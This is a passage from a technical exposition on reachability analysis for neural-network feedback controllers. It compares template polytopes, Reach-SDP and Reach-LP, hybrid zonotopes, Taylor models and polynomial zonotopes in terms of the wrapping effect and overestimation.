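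A rotation by 45 degrees sends each of the octagon's eight directions to a neighbouring one. With unit-length directions, the square $[-1,1]^2$ has offsets of 1 along the axes and $\sqrt2$ along the diagonals. After one step these values swap and describe the rotated square exactly. The box template has no diagonal directions, so it bounds each diagonal by combining two axis offsets, and the box grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per step.

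Choosing directions that fit the closed loop helps more than adding directions. Under a rotation by 30 degrees, a regular octagon grows by 7.3 per cent per step, or by a factor of about 2.3 per full turn, compared with 42 for boxes. A template with 16 evenly spaced directions still grows by 23 per cent per turn, but one with 12 is exact.

### An octagon for the running example

In the running example, $M = \begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$ turns the state by about 41.4 degrees in suitable coordinates. Because its cosine is exactly 0.75, this angle is not a rational multiple of a full turn, so no finite list of directions maps to itself.

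A template that fits the closed loop only approximately can still slow the growth of the bounds. Collecting the weights $y_j$ in a matrix $Y$ gives the bound $b(k+1) \le Y b(k)$, so $\rho(Y)$ limits the growth rate as $\rho(|M|)$ does for boxes. For the direction $(1,0)$, the verifier needs the extent of the old set in direction $(0.75, 0.5)$. Boxes only allow the decomposition $0.75\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,1)$, but the octagon also allows $0.25\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(1,1)$. Doing the same for the other directions gives a rate of about 0.58, compared with 1.0 for boxes and 0.5 for the true set. The table shows hull radii, starting from the square of radius $(1,1)$.

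| Step | True set | Octagon | Plain boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.25, 0.50) | (1.25, 0.50) | (1.25, 0.50) |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.34) | (0.33, 0.34) | (1.20, 0.59) |
| 5 | (0.065, 0.033) | (0.12, 0.10) | (1.20, 0.60) |
| 10 | (0.0027, 0.0015) | (0.0077, 0.0067) | (1.20, 0.60) |

With the disturbance of radius $(0.01, 0.01)$ that made the boxes drift without limit, the octagon's hull settles at $(0.038, 0.029)$, close to the true value of $(0.033, 0.027)$.

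### Computing the offsets with a network in the loop

For a linear plant with a neural controller, the next offset is

$$b_i = \max_{x \in \hat{\mathcal{X}}_k} d_i \cdot \big(Ax + BN(x)\big).$$

For a ReLU network, this is an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each unit that can switch. The time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of such units. Faster methods compute only an upper bound on the maximum.

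Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, describe each ReLU by quadratic conditions. If a unit has input $z$ and output $y$, then $y \ge z$, $y \ge 0$ and $y^2 = zy$, and together these hold only for $y = \max(0,z)$. Further conditions link pairs of units, because the difference between two outputs has the same sign as the difference between their inputs and is no larger. The method multiplies all these conditions, and those that define the current set, by weights and adds them up. It then looks for weights that make

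$$b_i - d_i\cdot x(k+1) = (\text{weighted sum of terms known to be} \ge 0) + (\text{a quadratic that is never negative}).$$

Such an equation proves that $b_i$ is a valid offset. A quadratic is never negative if its matrix has no negative eigenvalue, so the method can find the smallest provable $b_i$ by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle. It solves one program per face.

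In their 2020 experiments, Hu and colleagues used the double integrator of the running example and a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. They had trained the network to imitate a model predictive controller, which chooses each input by optimising over the next few steps. Using the octagon's eight directions, they proved that every state in $[2.5,3]\times[-0.25,0.25]$ reaches $[-0.25,0.25]^2$ within six steps without violating the limits on position and velocity. For a quadrotor with six state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, they used ellipsoids and verified ten steps, or one second of flight. They chose ellipsoids because good face directions are very hard to find in higher dimensions.

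Everett and colleagues use linear programs instead, in a method called Reach-LP. CROWN supplies an upper and a lower affine function for the control input. The sign of each entry of $d_i^{\mathsf T}B$ shows whether a larger input pushes the state outwards or inwards in direction $d_i$, and the method picks the upper or lower function accordingly. With the chosen functions written as $u = \Upsilon x + \gamma$, the quantity to maximise becomes

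$$d_i \cdot (A + B\Upsilon)\,x + d_i \cdot B\gamma,$$

which is linear in $x$. The plant and the controller can therefore cancel before the maximum is taken over the set. If the network is affine on the set and CROWN's functions match it, $A + B\Upsilon$ is just $M$, and the program reduces to the update rule.

Their December 2021 comparison used the double integrator and a network with two hidden layers of 5 units each. They measured error as the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the box around simulated states, minus 1.

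| Method | Run time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Control boxed separately, using CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, initial set in 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.6 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 pieces | 670 | 12 |

The first two rows use the same kind of network bounds, so the factor of about 400 between them comes mostly from separating the control from the state. An earlier conference version, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), claimed sets ten times tighter than Reach-SDP's in half the time, and the journal article claims sets five times tighter in 1/150 of the time. Both claims depend on splitting the initial set for the linear programs but not for Reach-SDP. When both methods use 16 pieces, Reach-SDP's sets are almost three times tighter, but it takes about 2,500 times as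 long.

These figures compare rectangles, so they also include wrapping that better network bounds would not remove. Everett and colleagues say that better face directions would improve both methods. In a separate test with 4, 8 and 35 faces, each increase made their sets tighter, and the run time grew in proportion to the number of faces. Any move away from boxes also loses the closed-form solution to the linear program, which took 0.017 seconds on the double integrator, compared with 0.229 seconds for a general solver.

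For a quadrotor with sensor and motion noise, the 2021 version of Reach-LP computed boxes for 12 steps in 0.11 seconds. It analyzed a 270-state model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds. On the double integrator, with a neural network of ten hidden layers, Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800.

### Deriving the directions

The update rule gives a way to construct directions that fit. If $M$ is invertible and the old set has a face $d\cdot x \le b$, then substituting $x = M^{-1}x'$ gives $(M^{-\mathsf T}d)\cdot x' \le b$ for the new state $x'$, so the new direction is $M^{-\mathsf T}d$. Since $M^{\mathsf T}$ maps this direction back to $d$, the old offset $b$ remains valid and exact.

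In the running example, the box's directions become $\pm(0,-2)$ and $\pm(2,3)$ after one step. They describe the true parallelogram exactly, with an area of 1. The octagon has an area of 1.5 and the box 2.5, even though all three have the same hull. Updating the directions this way is the parallelepiped method, except that the polytope can have extra faces. If the eigenvalues differ in magnitude, the directions become nearly parallel, as the columns of $B_k$ do in that method.

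Entesari and Fazlyab extend the construction to a ReLU network, whose layers are rarely invertible. Their 2022 method carries a matrix $C$ of face directions, one per row, through the layers:

```
for each layer of the network, with weight matrix W:
    C := C * pseudoinverse(W)
    if W has more outputs than inputs:
        add to C the directions that W cannot reach, with both signs
    if a ReLU follows:
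        add the negative coordinate directions to C
remove directions that are nearly parallel to others
```

The pseudoinverse is the usual substitute for an inverse when a matrix is not square. If a full-rank layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, the resulting directions are exactly those of the mapped polytope. If the layer has fewer outputs, different inputs can produce the same output, and the directions are only an educated guess. The ReLU adds faces because its outputs cannot be negative. In their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab discarded one of any two directions with a cosine above 0.98 (an angle below about 11.5 degrees).

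The method runs this procedure separately for $Ax$ and $BN(x)$ and merges the two lists of directions, because this worked better in tests than treating the loop as one network. The directions therefore reflect the uncontrolled plant and the network, but not how the two cancel. In the running example, the plant's part of the list after the first step is $\pm(1,-1)$ and $\pm(0,1)$, rather than the directions derived from $M$.

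The step that adds unreachable directions is useful even without the rest of the algorithm. For $B = (0.5, 1)$, it adds $(2,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $B$. In this direction the control has no effect:

$$2x_1(k+1) - x_2(k+1) = 2x_1(k) + x_2(k).$$

The network can be as hard to bound as it likes, and the offset for this face will contain no new relaxation error.

### Solving each offset from the initial set

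Entesari and Fazlyab also avoid feeding the template back. They rewrite one step of the loop as an ordinary ReLU network, using the identity $x = \max(x,0) - \max(-x,0)$ to carry the state past the controller. Chaining $k$ copies of this network gives a deeper one that maps the initial state directly to the state at step $k$. Each offset is the largest value of one linear function of the deeper network's output over the initial box.

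A branch-and-bound search finds this maximum. It splits the initial box, bounds the maximum on each piece from above and below, and discards pieces that cannot contain the largest value. It stops when the overall upper and lower bounds agree to within a chosen tolerance. The offsets are accurate to within that tolerance, but the polytope still includes any unreachable states that the constraints in its chosen directions don't exclude.

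The method does not use the set computed at one step to compute the next, so there is no wrapping in the narrow sense, even with badly chosen directions. The directions affect only how closely each computed set fits the reachable set. The experiments do not isolate the benefit of adaptive directions, because the methods compared also differ in how many directions they use and, in the case of Reach-LP, in feeding computed sets back. On the double integrator, the method solved 74 optimisation problems over six steps, or about 12 directions per step, while the other methods used four. Entesari and Fazlyab describe their sets as considerably less conservative, especially at later steps, but they show this only in plots and give no ratio.

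The run times from 2022 are easier to compare. On the double integrator, the adaptive method took 10 seconds and Reach-LP took 1.1 seconds with its faster way of splitting the initial set. On the quadrotor, with 12 steps and a very small initial set, the adaptive method took 214 seconds and Reach-LP took 18.8. Reach-LP with uniform splitting timed out after 27 hours. The adaptive method's computation can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, because it splits the initial box, and the chained network gets deeper with every step.

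### Constrained and hybrid zonotopes

Even ideal directions leave some empty space in the enclosure, because a ReLU controller can bend the reachable set into a shape that no single convex polytope matches. Hybrid zonotopes can represent such shapes. They build on constrained zonotopes, which are ordinary zonotopes whose factors $\beta_i$ must also satisfy linear equations. These equations cut pieces off the zonotope, so a constrained zonotope can represent any bounded convex polytope. A hybrid zonotope adds binary factors $\sigma_j$, each either $-1$ or $1$:

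$$\{\, c + G\beta + H\sigma \;:\; |\beta_i| \le 1,\ \sigma_j \in \{-1,1\},\ P\beta + Q\sigma = q \,\}.$$

Every choice of the binary factors selects one constrained zonotope, possibly an empty one, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of them all.

The graph of a ReLU on an interval that contains zero is two line segments, and one binary factor selects between them. The verifier adds such a graph for each unit that may switch and ties its input to the previous layer with equations. As *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) states, the image of a hybrid zonotope under a ReLU network is exactly another hybrid zonotope. The state and control keep their shared factors, so a linear plant can combine them without loss. For such a loop, the representation has no wrapping, dependency loss or relaxation error.

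Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact sets for loops in which both the plant model and the controller are ReLU networks with internal memory, but the description of these sets grows with each step. Each unit that can switch adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations. If ten units can switch at every step, 20 steps add 800 continuous generators, 200 binary ones and 600 equations. A set of this size is easy to store, but even finding its exact interval hull takes two mixed-integer optimisations per state variable, each with up to $2^{200}$ combinations of binary values.

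To limit this, Zhang and Xu allow only a fixed number of binary factors. If a unit's input lies in $[\alpha,\beta]$ with $\alpha < 0 < \beta$, the smallest convex set around its graph is a triangle of area $-\alpha\beta/2$. The method ranks all such units, across all layers and time steps, by this area. It represents the units with the largest triangles exactly and replaces the rest with their triangles by letting the binary factor take any value between $-1$ and $1$. A unit with inputs in $[-1,1]$ has a triangle of area 0.5 and one with inputs in $[-0.1,1]$ has a triangle of area 0.05, so the first ranks higher. The area does not measure how strongly a unit affects the next state. Zhang and Xu note that other rankings would also work.

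Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and a high enough limit makes it exact. A low limit makes the optimisations easier but doesn't shorten the description. With a limit of 20 in the example above, the description still has 980 continuous generators and 600 equations. The triangles add relaxation error but no wrapping, because the set keeps all its equations from one step to the next.

Another option is to shrink the network before the analysis. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) removes neurons that contribute little to the next layer and bounds the resulting error, with a tolerance the user can adjust. That work analyses networks on their own, but in a feedback loop the error would enter again at every step, like the control error $e$ in the zonotope example.

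Removing redundancy can shorten a set's description without losing accuracy, but making the set convex may lengthen it greatly. In an example from *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) based on a ReLU network with two inputs, removing redundancy reduced one set from 83 continuous generators, 20 binary generators and 71 equations to 21, 5 and 14. Computing the exact convex hull of this smaller set with the paper's method then produced a constrained zonotope with 2,047 generators and 1,792 equations. A template polytope would be a much shorter convex enclosure, but it would require one mixed-integer optimisation per direction, and using it as the next step's input would bring wrapping back.

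## Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear plants

A linear map turns a parallelogram into another parallelogram, but a nonlinear plant bends it. For example, the map $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1,\,x_2+x_1^2)$ turns the segment from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ into an arc of a parabola. The arc has no area, but every convex set that contains it also contains the region between the arc and the chord joining its ends, which has area 4/3. If the next step applies the inverse map, the true set returns to the original segment, while the tightest convex enclosure is mapped to a dome of height 1. Boxes, parallelepipeds, zonotopes and template polytopes are all convex, so better axes or face directions cannot prevent this growth.

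Splitting the initial set helps partly because smaller sets bend less. An initial segment a tenth as long produces an arc a hundredth as high. For larger sets, a verifier can use enclosures with curved boundaries.

### What a Taylor model is

A Taylor model encloses a function $f$ on a box $D$ between two shifted copies of a polynomial:

$$f(a) \in p(a) + I \quad \text{for all } a \in D.$$

The interval $I$ is the remainder. For example, $1 + x + \tfrac12x^2 + [-0.112, 0.112]$ is a Taylor model of $e^x$ for $|x| \le \ln 2$. To describe a set of states, the verifier uses one Taylor model per coordinate, all in the same variables. These variables usually stand for the deviations of the initial state from its centre. The parabola's arc is $x_1 = a$, $x_2 = a^2$ with $a$ in $[-1,1]$ and no remainder.

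To multiply two Taylor models, the verifier multiplies their polynomials and keeps the terms up to a chosen order. It bounds everything else with intervals and adds the result to the remainder. Terms that cancel therefore do so before any interval arithmetic, which greatly reduces dependency loss. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, gives the example

$$\frac{1}{1+x} + \frac{1}{1-x} - \frac{2}{1-x^2},$$

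which is zero for every $x$ between $-1$ and 1. For $x$ in $[-0.1,0.1]$, plain interval arithmetic returns an interval of width 0.42, while a Taylor model of order 5 returns one of width 0.000004.

A higher order does not always tighten the bounds. On the same interval, $1/(1+x+100x^2)$ lies between 0.476 and 1.003, and plain interval arithmetic gives $[0.476, 1.111]$. A first-order expansion about zero gives $[-0.11, 2.11]$, and higher orders make the bounds worse because the Taylor series diverges at the ends of the interval. Higher orders also require more computation, since a polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has up to $\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients. For six variables, that is 210 at degree 4 and 3,003 at degree 8.

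### One integration step

Neher and colleagues work through the system $\dot u = v$, $\dot v = u^2$, with $u$ starting in $[0.95,1.05]$ and $v$ in $[-1.05,-0.95]$. They write the initial set as $u = 1+a$ and $v = -1+b$, where $a$ and $b$ lie in $[-0.05,0.05]$, and take steps of length 0.1 with polynomials of order 3. (In a neural feedback loop, the control input is constant during a control step, so a solver can treat it as another state with a derivative of zero.)

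The first half of the step finds the polynomial by Picard iteration. The differential equation is equivalent to

$$u(\tau) = u(0) + \int_0^\tau v(s)\,ds, \qquad v(\tau) = v(0) + \int_0^\tau u(s)^2\,ds.$$

Inserting a guess on the right produces a better guess on the left. The constant guess $u = 1+a$, $v = -1+b$ gives

$$u = 1 + a - \tau + b\tau, \qquad v = -1 + b + \tau + 2a\tau + a^2\tau.$$

After two more rounds, all terms up to order 3 are correct. At $\tau = 0.1$ the polynomials are

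$$u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b, \qquad v = -0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a^2.$$

The term $0.1a^2$ is the bend, which a zonotope would have to enclose in an extra generator.

In the second half, the solver finds a remainder by choosing a trial interval for each coordinate, adding it to the polynomial, and substituting the sum into the right-hand side of the integral equations. If the original sum contains the result, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it also contains the true solution. If not, the solver widens the trial intervals or shortens the step. In the example, the intervals $[-0.000051, 0.000079]$ for $u$ and $[-0.000176, 0.000161]$ for $v$ pass this test. They hold for every $\tau$ from 0 to 0.1, so the Taylor model also encloses the motion between the two sampling times.

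The next step starts from the new polynomials and must account for the old remainders. After this step, both remainders are about twice as wide.

### Why the remainder still wraps

If a step multiplies the state by a matrix $M$, the solver multiplies the polynomial's coefficients by $M$, and positive and negative products can cancel as they do in a zonotope. But the remainder is a box, and the solver encloses its image in a new box at each step, so after $k$ steps the remainder's radius has grown at least as fast as $|M|^k$. For a nonlinear plant, the derivative of the flow takes the place of $M$.

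Neumaier proves that this growth is unavoidable unless the method treats the remainder differently. In his proof, the nonnegative matrix $|M|$ has a nonnegative eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $q = \rho(|M|)$, scaled so that its largest entry is 1. If rounding errors make every coordinate of the first remainder's radius at least $\delta$, then that radius is at least $\delta v$. Each step multiplies this lower bound by $q$, so after $k$ steps the radius is at least $q^{k-1}\delta v$.

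A higher order makes $\delta$ smaller but leaves $q$ unchanged, so it only delays the blow-up. For a rotation by 45 degrees, $q = \sqrt2$, so a remainder of $10^{-4}$ reaches 1 after 27 steps. A remainder of $10^{-16}$, about the size of a rounding error, takes 107 steps.

In another of Neumaier's examples, the growth is much faster:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}6.2&-3.8\\6.3&-3.7\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(M) = 2, \qquad \rho(|M|) = 10.$$

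This matrix describes a nonlinear oscillator near an unstable equilibrium. Trajectories that start within $3\times10^{-15}$ of the equilibrium are still within 0.002 of it after 35 steps, but a remainder of $10^{-16}$ reaches 1 after 16 steps.

### Shrink wrapping

Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino, who popularised Taylor models in the 1990s with their software COSY Infinity, developed two remedies. The first, shrink wrapping, enlarges the polynomial part until it covers the remainder, which can then be set to zero:

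```
subtract the constant part of the Taylor model
multiply by the inverse of its linear part       # the map is now near the identity
bound the nonlinear terms, their derivatives and the remainder
compute stretching factors slightly above 1
stretch the polynomial, undo the first two steps, set the remainder to zero
```

This makes the set larger but can reduce surplus in later operations. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, illustrates the benefit by squaring a variable. Let $x = a + e$ with $|a| \le 1$ and $|e| \le 0.1$. When Taylor arithmetic multiplies $x$ by itself, it treats the two occurrences of $e$ as independent and encloses $x^2$ in $[-0.21, 1.21]$. If the verifier first replaces $x$ with $1.1a$, the range of $x$ is unchanged, but the square is $1.21a^2$, which lies in $[0, 1.21]$.

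Bünger also found that the original theorem behind shrink wrapping is false. Makino and Berz multiplied the polynomial's values by a factor $q$, and their proof assumed that this moves the set's boundary outwards by at least a certain distance along every axis. That holds for a box around the origin, but the boundary of a curved set can move inwards along an axis even as every point moves away from the origin. In one of Bünger's counterexamples, the formula gives $q = 2$, but the doubled set does not contain a point of the original set. Other counterexamples have arbitrarily small nonlinear terms and remainders, so the theorem can fail even for nearly linear steps.

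His correction stretches the domain of the variables instead of the polynomial's values. Neher and colleagues illustrate the original rule with

$$2 + 4a + \tfrac12a^2 + [-0.2,0.2], \qquad 1 + 3b + ab + [-0.1,0.1],$$

where $a$ and $b$ lie in $[-1,1]$, and obtain a factor of 1.1125 for both coordinates. Under Bünger's conditions, it is enough to let $a$ range up to about 1.07 and $b$ up to about 1.09. These factors come from his refined version, which bounds each coordinate separately. His simpler version, with one common factor, has no solution for this example because the term $ab$ is too large compared with the linear terms.

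Shrink wrapping can therefore fail when the nonlinearity is strong. It can also fail when the linear part is nearly singular, because the method has to invert it. For a linear plant, shrink wrapping amounts to the parallelepiped method and breaks down in the same way when the eigenvalues differ in magnitude. This is a serious limitation for control problems, because stable loops often contract faster in some directions than in others. Neumaier adds that the variables no longer represent the initial state after the first stretch, so the verifier can't trace a late state back to its starting point.

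### Preconditioning and blunting

Preconditioning, the second remedy, keeps the remainder but expresses it in better coordinates. It writes the state as $c + By$, as in the methods with moving axes, but $y$ is now a Taylor model in the initial variables rather than a box. Here $c + By$ is called the left model and $y$ the right model.

```
for each time step:
    integrate c + B y for all y in [-1,1]^n      # the right model is not needed
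    c := constant part of the result
    L := linear part of the result
    choose new axes B' based on L
    move everything except c and B' into the right model,
        multiplying it by the inverse of B'
    B := B', rescaled so that the right model stays in [-1,1]^n
```

Setting $B' = L$ gives parallelepiped preconditioning, and setting $B'$ to the orthogonal factor $Q$ from $L = QR$ gives QR preconditioning. For a linear plant, the remainder in the right model follows the same recurrence as in the corresponding interval method, with the matrix $|B_{k+1}^{-1}MB_k|$, so the eigenvalue results for the QR method also apply here.

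The rescaling is necessary for soundness. A Taylor model is valid only on its own domain, so the right model's range must lie inside the left model's domain. Neher and colleagues illustrate the failure by inserting a model of $\cos x$ into the model of $e^x$ above, which is valid only up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. At $x = 0$ the result is $[2.339, 2.662]$, which does not contain the true value, $e \approx 2.718$.

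Preconditioning also has drawbacks. The solver integrates the whole box of $y$ values, which is larger than the true set, and usually takes shorter steps to compensate. Preconditioning helps only after several steps. In the quadratic example, the remainder of $u$ after two steps is 0.00076 wide with QR preconditioning and 0.00028 wide without it.

Blunting, a third way to choose $B'$, is a compromise between these two. Nedialkov and colleagues proved that blunting and the QR method propagate old errors at the same long-run rate for a linear plant whose eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes. The two can differ by a temporary factor that depends on $\epsilon$, the multiple of $Q$'s columns that blunting adds. This factor lies between 0.5 and 2 for $\epsilon = 1$, but between about 0.001 and 1,000 for $\epsilon = 0.001$.

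Their bound on how much the inverse of the blunted axes can magnify a new error also depends on $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 1$, the bound is $2\times3^{n-1}$, or 486 with six states. It is already about a million with two states when $\epsilon = 0.001$. Bünger's *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (2021) reviews all these variants and one with curvilinear axes, which follow the path of the solution.

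### A comparison on linear plants

Neher and colleagues compared COSY Infinity with AWA, Lohner's interval solver, on three linear systems with three states each. One system contracts at different rates along different axes, one rotates, and one does both. Each initial interval was 0.002 wide. The table gives the width of the first coordinate at time 100, or the time at which the program stopped.

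| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | 0.0017 | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| Parallelepiped method | stopped at 52.6 | 0.0030 | stopped at 75.2 |
| QR method | 0.0017 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Taylor model, plain remainder | $7\times10^{22}$ | $2\times10^{37}$ | $2\times10^{44}$ |
| Taylor model, shrink wrapping | $3\times10^{111}$ | 0.0030 | $3\times10^{107}$ |
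| Taylor model, QR preconditioning | 0.0017 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |

The results agree with the theory, except that the plain Taylor model fails on the contracting system, where even plain boxes succeed. Neher and colleagues had expected the model to work there and could not explain the failure.

The likely reason is dependency loss in the remainder test. For a linear plant $\dot x = Fx$ and a step of length $h$, the new remainder's radius must satisfy

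$$r_{\text{new}} \ge r_{\text{old}} + h|F|\,r_{\text{new}}.$$

Taking the absolute value of $F$ turns its negative diagonal entries, which damp the state, into growth terms. The remainder grows at least like $e^{\rho(|F|)t}$, where $\rho(|F|)$ is about 0.82, 1.14 and 1.31 for the three systems. Working backwards from the reported widths at these rates gives an initial remainder between $1\times10^{-13}$ and $2\times10^{-13}$ for all three, a plausible size for accumulated rounding errors. Wrapping does not cause this growth in the contracting system, because flipping the sign of the third coordinate makes every entry of the step matrix nonnegative, so re-boxing adds no width.

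### The dispute over Taylor models

Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, claim that Taylor model methods represent the flow of large sets "with very little overestimation". Neumaier called Berz's earlier claim of a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect" unfounded because it had no theory and very few examples to support it.

Neumaier reports that COSY followed an asteroid for ten years in a complicated model of the solar system with only moderate wrapping. Makino compared COSY with AWA on an asteroid's orbit after tuning both programs. COSY's overestimation per revolution was about a thousandth of AWA's, although it needed about 60 times as much computing time. AWA completed only about three revolutions.

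The two sides were partly discussing different methods, since Neumaier's proof applies to Taylor models without a remedy for wrapping, while the asteroid computation used shrink wrapping. Neumaier accepted that curved sets reduce the wrapping that comes from nonlinearity, and attributed the rest of the computation's success to shrink wrapping and the nature of the problem. In a stable orbit, nearby trajectories neither converge nor separate exponentially, which suits the parallelepiped method. He conjectured that shrink wrapping works well for all volume-preserving systems that are stable in this sense everywhere.

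Neumaier expected trouble when a trajectory passes through an unstable region, and offered his oscillator as a test. Its orbits are periodic, but most pass near the unstable resting point. When Lohner ran AWA on a trajectory starting $2^{-8}$ from that point, the bounds stayed within 0.01 for about 20 periods, compared with about one period for a trajectory starting $2^{-16}$ away. Neumaier had no COSY result because the then-current version of the integrator was not public.

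For nonlinear plants, later work offers experiments but little theory. On the quadratic example, with order 18 and QR axes in both programs, AWA's sets began to grow explosively near time 2.8 and it stopped at 3.75, while COSY continued to time 6. Neher and colleagues attribute this to COSY's non-convex sets. They deferred the analysis of nonlinear remainders to future research because the left model's nonlinear terms also act on the right model's remainder. In 2016 Nedialkov and colleagues reported that they could not extend their own analysis to nonlinear systems, or even to time-varying linear ones. Bünger proves in a corrected theorem that shrink wrapping is sound, but says the evidence for its efficiency is still only numerical.

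The claim of very little overestimation is therefore credible for some nonlinear systems, but no theorem supports it in general. The proven cases don't include neural feedback loops, even those with a linear plant, because the loop's matrix changes with the network's slope.

### Symbolic remainders in Flow*

Flow*, a Taylor-model tool on which several verifiers for neural feedback loops build, offers another option. It stores past remainders separately, as an unreduced zonotope does under a changing map, instead of merging them into one box. It pairs the error box $J_i$ from step $i$ with a matrix $P_i$, the product of the linear parts $\Phi_{i+1}, \dots, \Phi_k$ of all later steps, and takes absolute values only when it needs a box for the total. It keeps the pairs in a queue of limited length:

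```
for each time step with linear part Phi:
    P_i := Phi P_i for every stored pair (P_i, J_i)
    J := box around the new errors of this step
    add the pair (identity, J) to the queue
    total remainder := sum of |P_i| J_i
    if the queue is full:
        replace all pairs with one box around the total
```

Wrapping now happens only when the queue fills up. Under a rotation by 45 degrees, re-boxing at every step multiplies an error by $(\sqrt2)^{100} \approx 10^{15}$ over 100 steps. Emptying the queue every 25 steps multiplies an old error by at most $\sqrt2$ each time, so four emptyings multiply it by at most 4.

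For a stable linear loop, a queue of length $L$ prevents exponential growth if $\rho(|M^L|) < 1$, the same condition as for boxing only every $L$-th iterate. For a loop that only rotates the plane, some exponential growth remains unless the rotation over $L$ steps is a multiple of 90 degrees, but a long queue makes it much slower. Kühn's cascade gives a stronger guarantee because it boxes large errors less and less often. A longer queue takes more computation because every step multiplies all the stored matrices.

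For a nonlinear plant, $\Phi_k$ is only one representative of the derivatives across the set. The new box $J_k$ must contain the difference between $\Phi_k$ and the other derivatives, multiplied by the total remainder. This term can dominate if the remainder is large or the plant is strongly curved. In that case, a longer queue won't help, but shorter steps or a smaller initial set may.

### Sparse polynomial zonotopes

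A polynomial plus a sum of mapped boxes is a polynomial plus a zonotope. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, turned this combination into a set representation of its own:

$$\Big\{ \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_j \beta_j h_j \;:\; \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1] \Big\}.$$

The factors $\alpha_k$ are dependent, meaning that one factor may appear in several terms. Each $\beta_j$ is independent and scales a single generator. One of their examples is

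$$\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1 + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\beta_1.$$

The representation is sparse because it lists only the terms that occur, with their exponents in the matrix $E$. An older format reserved a generator for every possible term up to a fixed degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, it needed 30,045,015 generators, even if all but one were zero.

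Every set described by a Taylor model is also a sparse polynomial zonotope. The polynomial supplies the dependent generators, and the remainder becomes one independent generator along each axis. After a linear map, a Taylor model must enclose its remainder in a box again, whereas a polynomial zonotope keeps the mapped generators and so incurs no wrapping.

The representation can also avoid dependency loss when related sets are added. Each dependent factor has an identifier, so the verifier can tell when both sets share a factor. The Minkowski sum of $\{\alpha_1\}$ and $\{-0.5\alpha_1\}$ is $[-1.5,1.5]$, but "exact addition", which matches the identifiers, gives $\{0.5\alpha_1\}$. The reachability algorithm uses exact addition at every step. It expands the plant's equation to second order around a point, computes the effects of the linear and quadratic terms separately, and adds them. It then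 adds a bound on the higher-order terms as an unknown disturbance.

### Where reduction and restructuring bring wrapping back

The quadratic terms multiply generators with each other, so 20 dependent generators can become 210 in a single step, and the algorithm has to reduce the number of generators regularly. It selects the shortest generators of both kinds and first encloses the polynomial terms among them in a zonotope, giving each term its own new factor. This causes dependency loss because the new factors vary independently. For example, the parabola's arc, $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, becomes the full box $[-1,1]\times[0,1]$. A term with only even exponents lies between 0 and 1, so its new generator needs only half the length. The algorithm then encloses the selected generators in a simpler shape, such as a box, and stores the result as $n$ independent generators. Later steps map this box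 and eventually enclose it in another box, so wrapping returns as in ordinary zonotopes.

Reduction also shifts the set's size from dependent to independent generators, and the quadratic step handles independent generators less precisely. For $x = \alpha + 0.1\beta$, where $\alpha$ is a dependent factor and $\beta$ an independent one, the square is $\alpha^2 + 0.2\alpha\beta + 0.01\beta^2$. The algorithm keeps $\alpha^2$ but gives each of the other two terms a new independent factor, so the enclosure has a lower bound of $-0.2$ even though $x^2$ is never negative.

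To counter this, Kochdumper and Althoff use an operation called restructuring, which reduces all the independent generators to $n$ and then treats their factors as dependent. In the example, $\beta$ becomes $\alpha_2$, and the next squaring keeps all three terms exactly. Relabeling the factors does not enlarge the set, but the reduction can, because it encloses all the accumulated errors in one simpler shape.

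Restructuring, like shrink wrapping, moves the remainder into the polynomial part. Shrink wrapping does this by stretching the existing variables, which requires inverting the linear part. Restructuring adds $n$ new variables instead, so it still works when the linear part is nearly singular. The extra variables make later steps require more computation, so the user sets a maximum number. If necessary, the algorithm stays within this limit by enclosing some of the older polynomial terms in a zonotope, which again loses dependencies.

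Frequent restructuring wraps the errors more often, but infrequent restructuring leaves the quadratic step with large independent generators. Kochdumper and Althoff restructure when the volume of the box around the independent part exceeds a chosen fraction of the volume of the box around the dependent part. This heuristic does not depend on how the next step will turn or stretch the set. They report that their sets substantially reduce wrapping in numerical examples, but the rule comes with no bound on growth over many steps.

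## Passing the state set through the network without boxing it

Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can closely enclose the reachable states of a nonlinear plant, but the verifier must also bound the network's output over the current state set at every control step. Many tools leave this to a separate network analyser, which often uses a different kind of set, in which case the verifier must convert sets in both directions.

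### What a conversion loses

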